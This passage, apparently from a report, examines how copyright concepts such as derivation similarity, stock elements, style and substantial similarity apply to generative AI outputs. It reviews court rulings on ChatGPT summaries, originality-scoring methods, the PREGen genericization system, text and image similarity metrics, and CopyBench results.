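Now let *x* be the original, and let *bg* be the background, which consists of the unprotected parts of *x*, the unprotected parts of *y*, and other relevant material such as public-domain books. Everyone may use the background for free. The "derivation similarity" of the two works is

*DerSim*(*x*, *y* | *bg*) = *LK*(*y* | *bg*) − *LK*(*y* | *bg*, *x*).

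Suppose the shortest program that writes a certain poem from the background alone is 2,000 bits long. If a program that can also read an earlier poem needs only 300 bits, the derivation similarity is 1,700 bits. If the earlier poem doesn't help, the similarity is about zero. Translating or reshuffling a text hardly lowers the score, because a program can reverse or repeat a mechanical change with little extra code. Counting matching words would miss such copying. It would also treat a copied novel and a copied list of facts alike, whereas under derivation similarity the facts are in the background and add nothing to the score.

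This definition needs no special rule for merger. If there are eight sensible ways to write a contest rule, a program that can read a list of them needs only three bits to pick one, so access to Morrissey's version hardly shortens the program. Scheffler and colleagues suggest that their measure could help courts decide how many alternatives are too few.

Calculating *LK* exactly for a real book or film would mean testing far more candidate programs than any computer could run. Scheffler and colleagues therefore turn the measure into a contest between the two sides:

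1. The parties agree on the background, and the court settles what copyright does not protect.
2. The copyright owner submits a program *P*, the producer, that makes *y* from the background and the original.
3. The defendant submits a program *R*, the reproducer, that makes *y* from the background alone. (This *R* is a program, not the set of reference works.)
4. The court checks that both programs work and subtracts the cost of *P* from the cost of *R*.
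5. The court decides whether the difference is large enough to count as substantial similarity.

Each side has a reason to find the shortest program it can, since a shorter *P* raises the result and a shorter *R* lowers it. The owner can also concede that parts of her work are free to use, which narrows the dispute to what she thinks the defendant took. If the programs would reveal trade secrets, the parties can use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The public record would then contain the result and a proof that it is correct, but not the programs.

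The procedure still requires a court to decide what is unprotected in each work, which outside material belongs in the background, and how large a difference is too large. Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge this. They want to simplify the comparison so that courts can spend their time on filtering, which they consider harder, and they leave out fair use. Aloni Cohen's later mathematical work on access also takes the ideas as given.

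The result also depends on how someone chooses to encode the works, which brings back the problem of the five levels. As a video file, *Hot Seat* takes billions of bits, nearly all of them for neon pictures and songs that both programs have to contain. Knowing the plot of the book might save a few hundred. Scheffler and colleagues recognise that their measure works badly when both programs are this long, and they rely on the owner to narrow her claim. If the parties instead encode the film as a list of events, the book might save about as many bits as before, but these would be most of the total.

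Scheffler and colleagues test the framework on *Feist*, *Baker*, *Altai*, the bee pin, the sweepstakes and a dispute over part numbers for screws, and report that it agrees with the courts each time. This is weak evidence, since the defendant won every case. The inputs also come partly from the courts' own conclusions. For *Altai*, Scheffler and colleagues assume, as the court had found, that whatever survived filtering was dissimilar, which almost guarantees a result near zero. A more informative test would use cases in which the owner won without proving word-for-word copying, with the background chosen by someone who did not know the verdict.

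A chatbot would also have no opposing parties to write the two programs, so its developer would have to write them, or estimate their lengths, for every output and every reference work.

### ChatGPT's summaries in court

American courts have begun to consider how the distinction between ideas and expression applies to AI outputs. The main case combines about a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The plaintiffs include the Authors Guild and the novelists David Baldacci, John Grisham and George R. R. Martin. They object to the use of their books in training, and also claim that ChatGPT's summaries of the books and outlines for sequels infringe their copyright.

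OpenAI asked Stein to dismiss the claim about outputs. At that stage a judge assumes, without weighing evidence, that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff. If so, the case continues, and the defendant can still win on the evidence before trial (summary judgment) or at trial.

On October 27, 2025, Stein refused to dismiss the claim. He discussed a detailed summary of Martin's *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel to one of Martin's books. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) reports that he applied the Second Circuit's "more discerning observer" test and treated setting, plot and characters as elements that copyright can protect. He thought such an observer could easily find the summary substantially similar to the novel because it conveyed the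 novel's "overall tone and feel" by repeating its plot, characters and themes. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), a reasonable jury could reach the same conclusion about the sequel outline.

Earlier that year, Stein had found that AI summaries of *New York Times* articles were not substantially similar to the articles. He explained the difference in a footnote, noting that the news summaries repeated facts, which nobody owns, and differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure. A filter that measured only how closely a summary followed its source could treat a summary of news the same as a summary of events that Martin invented.

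In *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, Matthew Sag, the legal scholar who named the Snoopy problem, calls the October ruling a "fundamental assault" on the distinction between ideas and expression in fiction. Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs* quotes his comparison of ChatGPT's 580-word summary of the novel with Wikipedia's, which covers much the same events in about 800 words. Stein had relied on earlier cases about a 128-page guide to the television series *Twin Peaks* and a set of children's versions of famous novels. He admitted that ChatGPT's summary was less detailed than those works, which Sag considers an understatement.

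Sag's comparison is persuasive about the level of detail. If 580 words of plot can infringe, many encyclopedia entries need a defence. But he also writes that the opinion suggests such summaries are "very likely infringing", when Stein decided only that a jury could find them so. Saul Ewing's *Class of Authors Can Pursue Copyright Infringement Claims Against OpenAI in SDNY*, a law firm's summary, goes further, saying Stein found the outputs substantially similar. Anyone who labelled training data from that description would mark the *Game of Thrones* summary as infringing, though its correct label is still unknown. Stein also took no view on fair use. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim* (2025) reports that he didn't go through the remaining outputs, most of which were "significantly less detailed".

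The parties have since gathered evidence, and OpenAI asked for summary judgment in September 2026. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the summaries as short factual accounts of plots and characters, like those on Wikipedia and Goodreads, and denies that the authors have shown any to be infringing. OpenAI also emphasises how rarely ChatGPT repeats the books' text. Its expert found fourteen verbatim or near-verbatim passages in a sample of 95 million outputs, the longest of them 122 words. OpenAI chose those figures to help its case, but even if they are right, they measure repeated text and so don't address the complaint about summaries, which concerns plots. A summary in new words would also pass OpenAI's output filter, which checks for sequences from the training data that the model is prone to repeat.

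In November, Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). The main question before him is whether training is fair use, and he could decide it without ruling on whether a summary is substantially similar to a novel.

### Later rulings

In another New York case, *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, news publishers sued the AI company Cohere over copies, close paraphrases and what they call "substitutive summaries" of their articles. The court refused to dismiss the claims. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup notes that the court also declined to treat any fixed percentage of copied text as decisive, because a short passage can be the heart of a work. Developers therefore cannot take an official value of *τ* from the ruling.

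In December 2025, Stein allowed part of the publisher Ziff Davis's lawsuit against OpenAI to proceed (*Opinion & Order*, 2025). Sookman, in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, reads the decision as confirming that claims over AI outputs can survive this early stage of a lawsuit.

In July 2026, a New York judge dismissed a case against the publisher Hachette. Robert Santora, a freelance artist who had designed covers for the novelist Sandra Brown, claimed that Hachette used AI to make newer covers that closely imitated his. The judge ruled that he had not shown substantial similarity, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. Farella Braun + Martel's *Romancing the AI* explains that such a claim is difficult because romance covers tend to share dramatic lighting, striking couples, flowing fabrics and bold lettering, which may be stock elements of the genre.

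A developer can learn more about similarity from this dismissal than from Stein's refusal to dismiss, because Santora's case for similarity failed before Hachette had to produce evidence. The result is provisional, as Law360's "for now" indicates, and it concerns a publisher's covers rather than an AI company's responsibility for what its users make.

Judges generally still require copyright owners to show substantial similarity. Whitford (2026), in *US judges stay true to 'substantial similarity' test*, reported in May that owners must plausibly allege it to pursue a claim that an AI output is an unauthorised adaptation. Two of the best-known AI copyright cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, give no guidance on comparing outputs with protected works because neither involved allegedly infringing outputs, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Is Winter Coming for OpenAI?* notes.

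A copyright case that did not involve AI shows how much work it can take to reach a final answer. Lynne Freeman claimed that Tracy Wolff's *Crave* novels, a vampire romance series, copied her unpublished manuscripts. Loeb & Loeb's *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney* (2026) describes how, in March 2026, a New York judge assumed that Wolff had access to the manuscripts and considered only substantial similarity. After four years of litigation, the judge granted summary judgment to Wolff and the other defendants in a 157-page opinion.

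### Whether copyright protects style

People often ask image generators for pictures "in the style of" a living artist. The usual legal answer is that copyright does not protect style. OpenAI's brief quotes a leading treatise, *Patry on Copyright*, which treats a work's overall style as unprotectable, along with important ideas and laboriously researched facts. On this view, refusing to imitate a style is a false refusal unless the picture would also copy something more specific.

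Benjamin Sobel (2024) argues in *Elements of Style* that copyright does protect some of what people call style. *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987) supports him. In that case, a New York court found that a poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* infringed Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover of the world as seen from Manhattan. The judge called style "one ingredient of 'expression'" and counted the stylistic resemblance against the film company. However, the poster also copied details of particular buildings, so the case doesn't establish that copying style alone infringes.

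The two views are closer than they seem, because "style" can mean different things. Copyright doesn't protect techniques such as grey watercolour or short, sad sentences. But the particular combination of palette, line and arrangement in one picture may be original expression, and a viewer might call that combination its style. Stein's two rulings show that courts consider such qualities. The news summaries' different style and tone helped OpenAI, and a shared "tone and feel" with *A Game of Thrones* hurt it.

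Sobel is therefore right that "style is free" is too simple a rule for a filter. Banning artists' names from prompts would not work either, because infringement requires copying from a particular work, and an artist's general manner belongs to no single work. The instruction to ChatGPT against imitating artists active after 1912 would block many lawful pictures but still allow a close copy if the user requested it without naming the artist.

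### When the user supplies the idea

In *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down* (2024), Mark Lemley argues that generative AI strains the distinction between ideas and expression. Copyright traditionally rewards the labour of turning an idea into finished words or pictures. With a generative model, the person's creativity may lie mainly in the request, while the system does most of that labour. The human contribution then looks more like an idea, and the expression comes from a machine that is not an author.

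Lemley also thinks this weakens similarity as evidence of copying. Two people who ask the same model for a sad watercolour of a lighthouse keeper burning his chairs may get nearly identical pictures, although neither has seen the other's. Someone could also copy another user's carefully written prompt and get a quite different picture. Lemley concludes that courts may have to abandon the present test for infringement or apply it very differently.

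His argument is strongest for disputes between users over what they made with AI. It matters less when the author of an existing book objects to an output, because her book contains human expression that a court can compare with the output in the usual way. But the division of labour he describes still affects where a developer should put a filter. A parent who asks for a picture book about a keeper who burns his furniture has supplied only an idea, and is entitled to a new book about it. If the model returns the text of *The Cold Lighthouse*, the protected expression came from the model, so a filter on the parent's request could not have detected it.

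## Stock elements

A picture book about a lighthouse keeper will probably contain a storm, a winding staircase and a ship in danger, whether a person or a model writes it. Nobody can stop other authors from using these elements, because they are standard for the subject. Copyright lawyers call them scènes à faire, a French theatrical term for scenes that have to be done. The rule now also covers stock characters, props, phrases and parts of computer programs.

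Judge Leon Yankwich introduced the term *scènes à faire* into American copyright law in *Cain v. Universal Pictures* (1942). The crime novelist James M. Cain had written a scene in which a couple shelter from a storm in a church, and a Universal film later included a similar scene. The scriptwriter admitted he had read the novel. Both versions involved playing the church piano, praying and going hungry. Yankwich ruled for the studio because a writer who strands two people in a church will naturally arrive at incidents like these.

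In *Walker v. Time Life Films* (1986), the Second Circuit applied the same reasoning to a book and a film about police work in the South Bronx. Both had drunks, prostitutes, rats and stripped cars, which the court thought would appear in any realistic work on the subject. Cendali (2020), in *Litigating Scènes à Faire*, gives the example of a story set under the sea, where it makes sense for the characters to pay with sand dollars and eat off oyster shells.

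Stock elements are free to copy because readers expect them, which distinguishes them from the other things copyright leaves free, although the categories overlap. Ideas are free because they are too abstract to own, but a stock element can be as concrete as a rat in a stairwell. Merger applies when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, whereas a writer can describe the South Bronx in countless ways, some of them without rats. Public-domain status usually depends on a work's age, so even a bizarre scene from an 1850 novel, which was never stock, is free to copy. A stock scene is free regardless of the work's age, even in a novel published last week.

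A developer needs to know what other works contain to tell whether an element is stock, whereas she can often check whether a work is in the public domain by looking up a date. Computers can, at least in principle, count how many works contain an element, so researchers have tried to measure this part of copyright law from data.

Courts have given little guidance on what counts as a stock element. According to the law review article *Copyright's Public Reliance Interests*, judges seldom explain why an element is stock, and they apply the scènes à faire doctrine inconsistently. Said (2023) also finds in *Grounding the Scènes à Faire Doctrine* that the doctrine is misunderstood, even though judges have extended it from literature and film to functional works.

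### Genre, date and combination

Whether an element is stock depends on the subject of the work. A derelict car is standard in a film about policing the South Bronx, but not in a film about a lighthouse. What counts as stock also changes over time. In 1868 the playwright Augustin Daly won a copyright case over a scene with a character tied to a railway track. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren (2024), in *Copyright Regenerated*, use this case to show how an original scene can become common property, since a court today would treat the railway scene as a cliché.

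Another example is a slogan for class rings, "U Got 2 Stand 4 Something". The owner of a country song with the line "You've got to stand for something" sued the ring seller, Jostens. In 1997 a New York court accepted that Jostens had taken the phrase from the song but found no infringement, because the phrase had become a cliché. It had appeared in sermons, political speeches and newspaper articles unrelated to the song.

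Hacohen and Elkin-Koren derive what they call the genericity principle from cases like these. Under this principle, copyright protects an expression less as it becomes more common. They argue on economic grounds that once many people use an expression to communicate, letting one owner restrict it harms the public more, and society gains little by rewarding someone for producing what everybody already has.

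The principle describes some cases better than others. In *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), a dispute over a spreadsheet program's menu commands, Judge Michael Boudin, writing separately, compared the commands to the QWERTY keyboard, which everyone uses because everyone has learned it. The majority thought the commands had never had protection, so their popularity made no difference. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), several outside groups urged the Supreme Court to hold that part of the Java programming language had become too standard to protect. The Court assumed that copyright did protect it and ruled for Google on fair use. Popularity helped Google's defence, but fair use also depends on several other things.

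Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, write that courts filter out elements that were stock at the date of the alleged infringement. A novelist who invents a scene that becomes popular could therefore have a weaker claim against someone who copies it thirty years later.

An author can also own an original combination of stock parts, which is the best basis for a claim over *The Cold Lighthouse*. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren accept that such combinations are protected, but they think combinations also become generic, more slowly if they are complex. A line from *The Wizard of Oz* can become an everyday expression long before the whole film becomes generic.

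### A score based on frequency

The simplest way to measure how common an element is would be to count it. Let *N* be the number of works in a collection and *n* the number that contain the element. An originality score could then be

*o* = log₂(*N* / *n*).

An element found in every work scores 0, and the score rises by 1 each time the element becomes half as common. Suppose an engineer has two collections of 1,000 stories each, one about lighthouses and one about towns under siege, and treats any element scoring below 3 as stock. An element is then stock if it appears in more than one story in eight.

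| Element | Lighthouse stories | Score | Siege stories | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A storm | 800 | 0.3 | 50 | 4.3 |
| A light fails | 400 | 1.3 | 20 | 5.6 |
| Someone burns the furniture | 4 | 8.0 | 250 | 2.0 |

The storm and the failing light are stock among lighthouse stories, while the burning furniture looks highly original, but the reverse is true among siege stories. The engineer has to decide which collection *The Cold Lighthouse* belongs with, and she cannot do so from the counts. Robert Walker (2020), in *Breaking with Convention*, suggests requiring people who register a copyright to name other works that have artistic or literary affinities with theirs. That would at least give courts a list to start from, although authors would have a reason to leave out the works most like their own.

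Combinations cause a different problem, because any long enough list of elements will be rare, even one drawn at random. If ten elements each appear in half of all stories, independently of one another, only about one story in a thousand will contain all ten, and the combination will score 10. Stock parts can therefore make an unusual whole, but the engineer can also make almost any story look original by describing it in more detail. Hand's levels of abstraction caused the same difficulty for similarity scores.

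### Using a generative model to measure what is common

Nobody has a table listing every element of every story, so *Not All Similarities Are Created Equal* (Hacohen, Haviv and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a generative model instead. Training makes a model more likely to produce patterns that were frequent in its data. The paper calls this tendency "data-driven bias" and suggests that courts could use it as evidence of what is generic.

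They illustrate it with three small demonstrations. In the first, they trained the image generator Stable Diffusion from scratch on 10,000 pictures containing either two or ten circles, then had it make 1,000 new pictures. Some contained other numbers of circles, but the model still favoured two and ten.

The second experiment used an already trained version of Stable Diffusion. The researchers erased part of a picture and had the model fill the gap. When they removed a dog from a photograph of a bench, the model drew an empty bench. When they removed the apple that hides the man's face in René Magritte's painting *The Son of Man*, it usually drew a man's face, even when they gave it the painting's title. Empty benches and uncovered faces are common, unlike Magritte's apple.

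The text experiment used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to complete idioms with the last word missing. It completed "put words in someone's" with "mouth", at a probability of 0.74. After "play it by", it gave the highest probability, 0.37, to "yourself" instead of "ear".

The second idiom is a problem for the proposal because "play it by ear" is as much a stock phrase as "put words in someone's mouth", and nobody owns either. A court that relied on GPT-2 would conclude that one was generic and the other original. A larger model would probably classify both as generic, but the result would then depend on which model the court chose. Two idioms and two edited pictures are also too few to show how often such a measure is wrong, and the study did not compare its results with what courts have treated as stock.

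*Copyright Regenerated*, by Hacohen and Elkin-Koren, describes how to turn this tendency into a score for pictures. It uses textual inversion, which searches for an artificial "word" (a list of numbers) that makes an image generator reproduce a given picture. A picture that needs only one such word counts as familiar and gets a low originality score, and pictures that need longer descriptions score higher. The score resembles the program lengths of Scheffler and colleagues, but uses a trained model in place of the shortest possible program.

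Hacohen and Elkin-Koren tested this approach on six pictures. One word was enough to reproduce a portrait of Barack Obama and Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, but not a less common portrait or a picture of a floating robot. The results were worse still for two pictures that were missing from the training data. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren call these results preliminary.

They want courts to use the scores to adjust how much similarity an owner must prove, requiring less for highly original works and more for generic ones. In a refusal target, *τ* would then vary from one reference work to the next. American courts already adjust the requirement in a similar way, as with the red bouncy ball. *Mio and konektra* rules this out in the European Union, so a developer could not use the same sliding threshold everywhere.

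Both 2024 papers present the score as evidence for a judge to weigh. Hacohen and colleagues object to automatic filters because, they say, filters turn a flexible standard into a rigid rule and so block too much or too little. A developer who used their score in a refusal target would be going against their advice.

### Releasing the most ordinary output

Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, do put a measure of originality into an automatic system. Their method changes what the user receives and never refuses. They define the originality of a work *c*, given a description *x*, as its average distance from the works that fit the description:

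Originality(*c* | *x*) = E[*d*(*c*, *y*)], with *y* drawn from *P*(*y* | *x*).

Here *P*(*y* | *x*) is the distribution of works that fit *x*, E is the average over that distribution, and *d* is a measure of how different two works are. Mickey Mouse is original as "a mouse" because he is far from most pictures of mice. Since nobody knows the true distribution, Chiba-Okabe and Su generate *n* pictures from the prompt and average the distances to those:

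estimated originality of *c* = (1/*n*) Σ *d*(*c*, *yᵢ*).

For *d* they mainly use CLIP, a model that converts each picture into a list of numbers so that a program can compare pictures. Genericization then takes three steps:

1. Generate *n* pictures from the prompt without showing them to the user.
2. Calculate each picture's average distance from the other *n* − 1.
3. Release the picture with the lowest average.

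Suppose a user asks for "a mustachioed character" and the system makes four pictures. A, B and C are ordinary men with moustaches, and D looks like Nintendo's Mario. A is a distance of 0.2 from both B and C, B and C are 0.4 apart, and D is 0.8 from each of the others. The average distance to the other three pictures is 0.40 for A, 0.47 for B and for C, and 0.80 for D, so the user gets A, which has the lowest average.

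Now suppose the user asks for "an Italian plumber", and A, B and C all look like Mario while D is some other plumber. With the same distances, the system again releases A, now a picture of Mario. Chiba-Okabe and Su found that this prompt distorts their measure. A picture of Mario scored as less original than the typical output of the image generator SDXL for "an Italian plumber", probably because so many of those outputs looked like him.

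With more neutral prompts, the measure worked as intended. The researchers tested pictures of Mario and Winnie the Pooh against five descriptions each, using 40 generated pictures at a time. Both characters generally scored as more original than typical outputs, especially when the description was vague. The researchers also ran the selection step 250 times for a detailed description of each character. None of the five generated pictures most similar to each character was selected.

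The PREGen system handles prompts that name a character by combining genericization with an existing safeguard. In that safeguard, a language model rewrites the prompt to remove the character, and a "negative prompt" lists what the image generator should avoid. PREGen then writes twenty variations of the cleaned prompt, makes a picture from each, and releases the most generic. In a test on 50 famous characters, GPT-4o judged whether each character appeared. The table gives the average number that appeared when the prompt was only the character's name.

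| Image generator | No safeguard | Rewriting and negative prompt | PREGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5 | 39.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| PixArt-α | 28.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| SDXL | 41.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from the older safeguard, though genericization removes at least half of what remains. When the prompts described the characters in about fifty words without naming them, 13 or 14 characters appeared with no safeguard, about one with the older method, and one or none with PREGen. The difference between the older method and PREGen is too small to mean much over three runs.

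These tests were also easier than the task would be in practice. The researchers supplied the correct character's name for the negative prompt, although they cite earlier work suggesting that a language model can usually find it. And GPT-4o judged only whether a character was recognisable, which does not settle whether a picture infringes.

PREGen's added safety makes its pictures less faithful to the details of the prompt. They kept the broad features of each character, such as being a cartoon mouse, about as well as the older method's pictures did. But for the fifty-word descriptions, the match score on Playground fell from 0.82 with no safeguard to 0.73 with the older method and 0.69 with PREGen. Someone who describes an unusual character of her own would get a more ordinary one, and because the system wouldn't refuse her request, she might not know that anything had happened. Chiba-Okabe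 and Su also warn that choosing the most typical picture could reinforce stereotypes about particular groups of people.

### Later work on measuring originality

In *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, Haviv, Sarfaty and colleagues (2024) extended the textual inversion score to descriptions of several artificial words. They measured how closely twenty generated pictures matched the source picture at each description length. They also checked that the model could still vary the picture, for example by putting a cat in it, to make sure it had not overfitted. On artificial data and a curated set of common and original pictures of houses, animals, people, artworks and sport, they report that pictures that were more original needed more words.

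Another of their experiments shows how much such a score could depend on the training data. When asked for a blue circle, a model trained only on blue squares and red circles drew a blue square and a red circle instead. A model trained on a much wider range of shapes, colours, sizes and textures could consistently draw combinations it had never seen. A blue circle might therefore score as highly original with the first model and ordinary with the second.

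*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) compares whole collections of machine-made and human-made works. It states that its test measures the size of the difference between them and does not supply the legal conclusion. PSALM, a system described in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), uses AI judges rather than counts to look for stock roles such as the wise old mentor.

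### Whether common means free to use

All the frequency-based methods rely on the inference that what is common in the data is free to use. Mario is a counterexample. He is common in training data because Nintendo and its licensees have published many pictures of him and fans keep drawing him, but that doesn't make him free to use. Protection can even grow with repetition, since fictional characters may gain protection as their owners develop them more fully, according to Haviv and colleagues.

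Hacohen and colleagues offer a partial answer: developers may need to remove duplicates and pirated or otherwise unlawful material from the data before measuring. Removing duplicates would help with a single photograph that appears on a thousand websites. It would not help much with Mario, who appears in thousands of different lawful pictures on licensed games, posters and lunchboxes. Removing infringing fan art would require someone to decide first which drawings infringe, and the score was supposed to help with that decision.

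Hacohen and Elkin-Koren also accept that fame can weaken protection. They think Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince would get a low originality score today, partly because so many artists have adopted Warhol's style. They acknowledge that their principle applies whether an expression became common through licensing or through infringement, and they are unsure whether that is desirable. If owners lost their rights when copying became widespread, they might sue over harmless uses to prevent that.

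The class-ring case suggests a better test than frequency alone. The court relied on sermons and speeches that had no connection with the song. An expression that many people use independently is a good candidate for a stock element, but one that people always take from the same source may just be popular. Counting how often Mario appears can't distinguish the two, because it doesn't show where each artist got him.

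The inference also fails in the other direction, since rare material can be free to copy. Each telephone number in Rural's directory was probably rarer than any line of poetry, but Feist was allowed to copy it. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren recognise that facts, ideas and methods are unprotected however rare they are, so a developer would still have to filter those out separately. Old conventions are harder to filter out. A plot device that every Victorian theatregoer knew might hardly appear in data collected from the modern web, and a frequency score would then wrongly count it as original to a writer who had only revived it.

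Hacohen and colleagues recommend comprehensive data, which would help with the Victorian theatre, and regular updates to keep up with changing culture. Those updates will increasingly include AI output. Suppose people use a model to write 9,000 new lighthouse stories, and 2,996 of them have a keeper who burns his furniture, because the model learned the scene from *The Cold Lighthouse*. The scene now appears in 3,000 of 10,000 lighthouse stories, and its score has fallen from 8.0 to 1.7, low enough to count as a stock element. Nearly all of that change came from the model's copying.

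*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a growing body of work to study whether individual works remain essential to what a generator can produce. The result depends on how new works differ from old ones. If new works mostly resemble existing ones, the generator can eventually produce any given output in several ways, and no single work remains essential. If some authors keep producing work very different from everything before it, even a very large collection can contain works that no others can replace.

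A developer could avoid counting its own model's output by limiting the collection to works from before the model came into use. But courts filter out stock elements as of the date of the alleged infringement, so as the collection aged, the system would keep treating scenes as original after human writers had made them stock.

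## Text overlap and image distance as substitutes for the legal test

Most copyright filters in use compare an output with a set of reference works and calculate how closely the words or pixels match. This takes little computation and reliably detects when a model repeats a book word for word. But the filters don't try to measure how original or common the matching material is, so they treat all of it alike, whether or not copyright protects it.

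### Counting matching words

Suppose one page of *The Cold Lighthouse* reads:

> It was a dark and stormy night. He fed his mother's chair to the fire, and she saved the fleet.

Two later books contain these passages:

> **Burglars:** It was a dark and stormy night. Two burglars sat in a van, eating crisps and arguing loudly about football.

> **Paraphrase:** The storm arrived after sunset. Mum's old seat went into his stove, where Mum kept every boat off the rocks.

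Anyone may use the first sentence of the original, a cliché that dates from an 1830 novel. The creative part is the second sentence, in which the burning chair becomes the mother who sat in it, and she rescues the boats. Of the two rewrites, only the paraphrase uses that image. One sentence might be too little to infringe, but if both rewrites continued in the same way for sixty sentences, the author would have a good claim against the paraphrase and none against the burglars passage.

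The simplest overlap measure is the longest run of words or characters that two texts share (the longest common substring). A single changed word ends the run. A second measure splits the new passage into short overlapping sequences, of three words for example, called n-grams, and counts how many also occur in the original. Scattered changes affect this score less, but it ignores the order in which the sequences appear.

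Edit distance is the smallest number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one passage into another, so a lower number means a closer match. It exaggerates the effect of reordering, because moving a paragraph counts as deleting every word in it and inserting them all again.

ROUGE-L, which researchers first used to grade automatic summaries, looks for the longest series of words that occur in both passages in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has *L* words, and the passages have *m* and *n* words, a common version of the score is

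ROUGE-L = 2*L* / (*m* + *n*).

The burglars passage shares eight words with the original in the same order: the seven in the opening sentence and a later "and". Each passage has twenty words, so the score is 16/40, or 0.40. The paraphrase shares only "his" and "the", so it scores 0.10.

| Measure | Burglars | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Longest matching run | 7 words | 1 word |
| Matching three-word sequences | 5 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
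| Edit distance | 12 changes | 19 changes |
| ROUGE-L | 0.40 | 0.10 |

All four measures rank the burglars passage as a closer copy than the paraphrase. Adjusting the threshold can't fix this, because any threshold strict enough to refuse the paraphrase would also refuse the burglars passage.

An engineer could imitate the filtration step in *Altai* by deleting known clichés before comparing texts. With the stormy night deleted, the burglars passage scores 0.08 and the paraphrase 0.12. The paraphrase now scores higher, as it should, but only because it shares "his" and "the" with the original, and a threshold of 0.10 would block a great deal of ordinary English. Filtering removes the false match but doesn't detect the real one, because the paraphrase expresses the copied material in different words. Paraphrased copies pass exact-match checks for the same reason.

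### Comparing meanings

Embeddings are an attempt to solve this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or passage, and as Lee and colleagues explain, common methods give similar lists to words with similar meanings. Programs often compare two lists *u* and *v* by the angle between them:

similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|).

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, most of which have no obvious meaning. Suppose there are only three, which represent how much a passage concerns fire, the sea and crime. The original might be (2, 2, 0), the paraphrase (2, 1, 0) and the burglars (0, 0, 3). Similarity to the original is then 0.95 for the paraphrase and 0 for the burglars, which agrees with the legal reading.

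Suppose a newspaper reports that a real keeper burned his late mother's furniture to guide some ships home. The report's embedding could also be (2, 2, 0), for a perfect score of 1, although the reporter copied nothing and nobody owns the facts. Judge Stein's two rulings on ChatGPT's summaries depended on this difference between reported facts and invented events. Embedding similarity can show that two passages are about the same subject, but copyright doesn't protect subjects. A test based on embeddings can therefore treat a shared idea as copied expression, while one based on word overlap misses expression copied in new words.

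### Distances between pictures

The simplest image measure compares pictures pixel by pixel. If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the brightness of the *i*-th pixel in each picture, from 0 for black to 1 for white, the distance over *n* pixels is

*d*(*a*, *b*) = √[(1/*n*) Σ (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)²].

If an image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is copied and shifted sideways by one pixel, the copy has white wherever the original has black, so its distance from the original is 1, the maximum. A plain grey rectangle has a distance of only 0.5. By this measure, the grey rectangle is more similar to the original than the shifted copy is, even though nobody could tell the copy from the original by eye.

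Perceptual measures are designed to match human vision more closely. One kind of perceptual hash shrinks a picture to an eight-by-eight grid and records whether each square is brighter than average, producing a 64-bit fingerprint. A program then counts how many bits differ between two fingerprints. This works well for finding resized copies of a photograph but discards nearly all the detail. Other measures, such as LPIPS, run both pictures through a neural network and compare its internal responses, using weights fitted to people's judgments of similarity. CLIP, which Chiba-Okabe and Su used to find the most generic picture, compares pictures at a still more general level.

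These image-distance methods cope better with small shifts, but they don't separate what a copyright covers from what it doesn't. Any two portraits of Miles Davis share his face, which Sedlik's copyright in his photograph does not cover. Sedlik's lighting and his arrangement of Davis's fingers may affect the score less than the black background that Von D left out of her tattoo. A familiar cartoon character in a new pose may also score as far from every reference picture. Researchers still use image distances as baselines for AI judges, which can at least be told what to disregard.

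### CopyBench

*CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) measured how often language models copied the wording of novels and how often they copied plots and characters. The models tested are now several generations old, but the experiment shows that a word-matching filter can miss copied plots and characters.

To test for literal copying, the researchers gave each model 758 200-word excerpts from sixteen copyrighted books, trying each excerpt with three versions of the prompt. They compared each continuation with the next 50 words of the book and counted it as copied if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.8.

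To test for copying of plots and characters, the researchers used 118 novels with summaries in CliffsNotes, a series of study guides. GPT-4 extracted about twenty important events from each summary. The researchers then gave the model being tested the beginning of a story, based on one of those events, and asked it to write an original story. A second model checked which of the other events appeared, while a program searched for character names that were not in the prompt. A story counted as copying events if it contained more than five of them, and as copying characters if it included more than three of those names.

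The table gives the percentage of outputs that counted as copying.

| Model | Wording | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 0.2 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 10.5 | 6.9 | 15.6 |
| The 70-billion model with MemFree | 0.6 | 7.2 | 15.5 |
| The 70-billion model after instruction training | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

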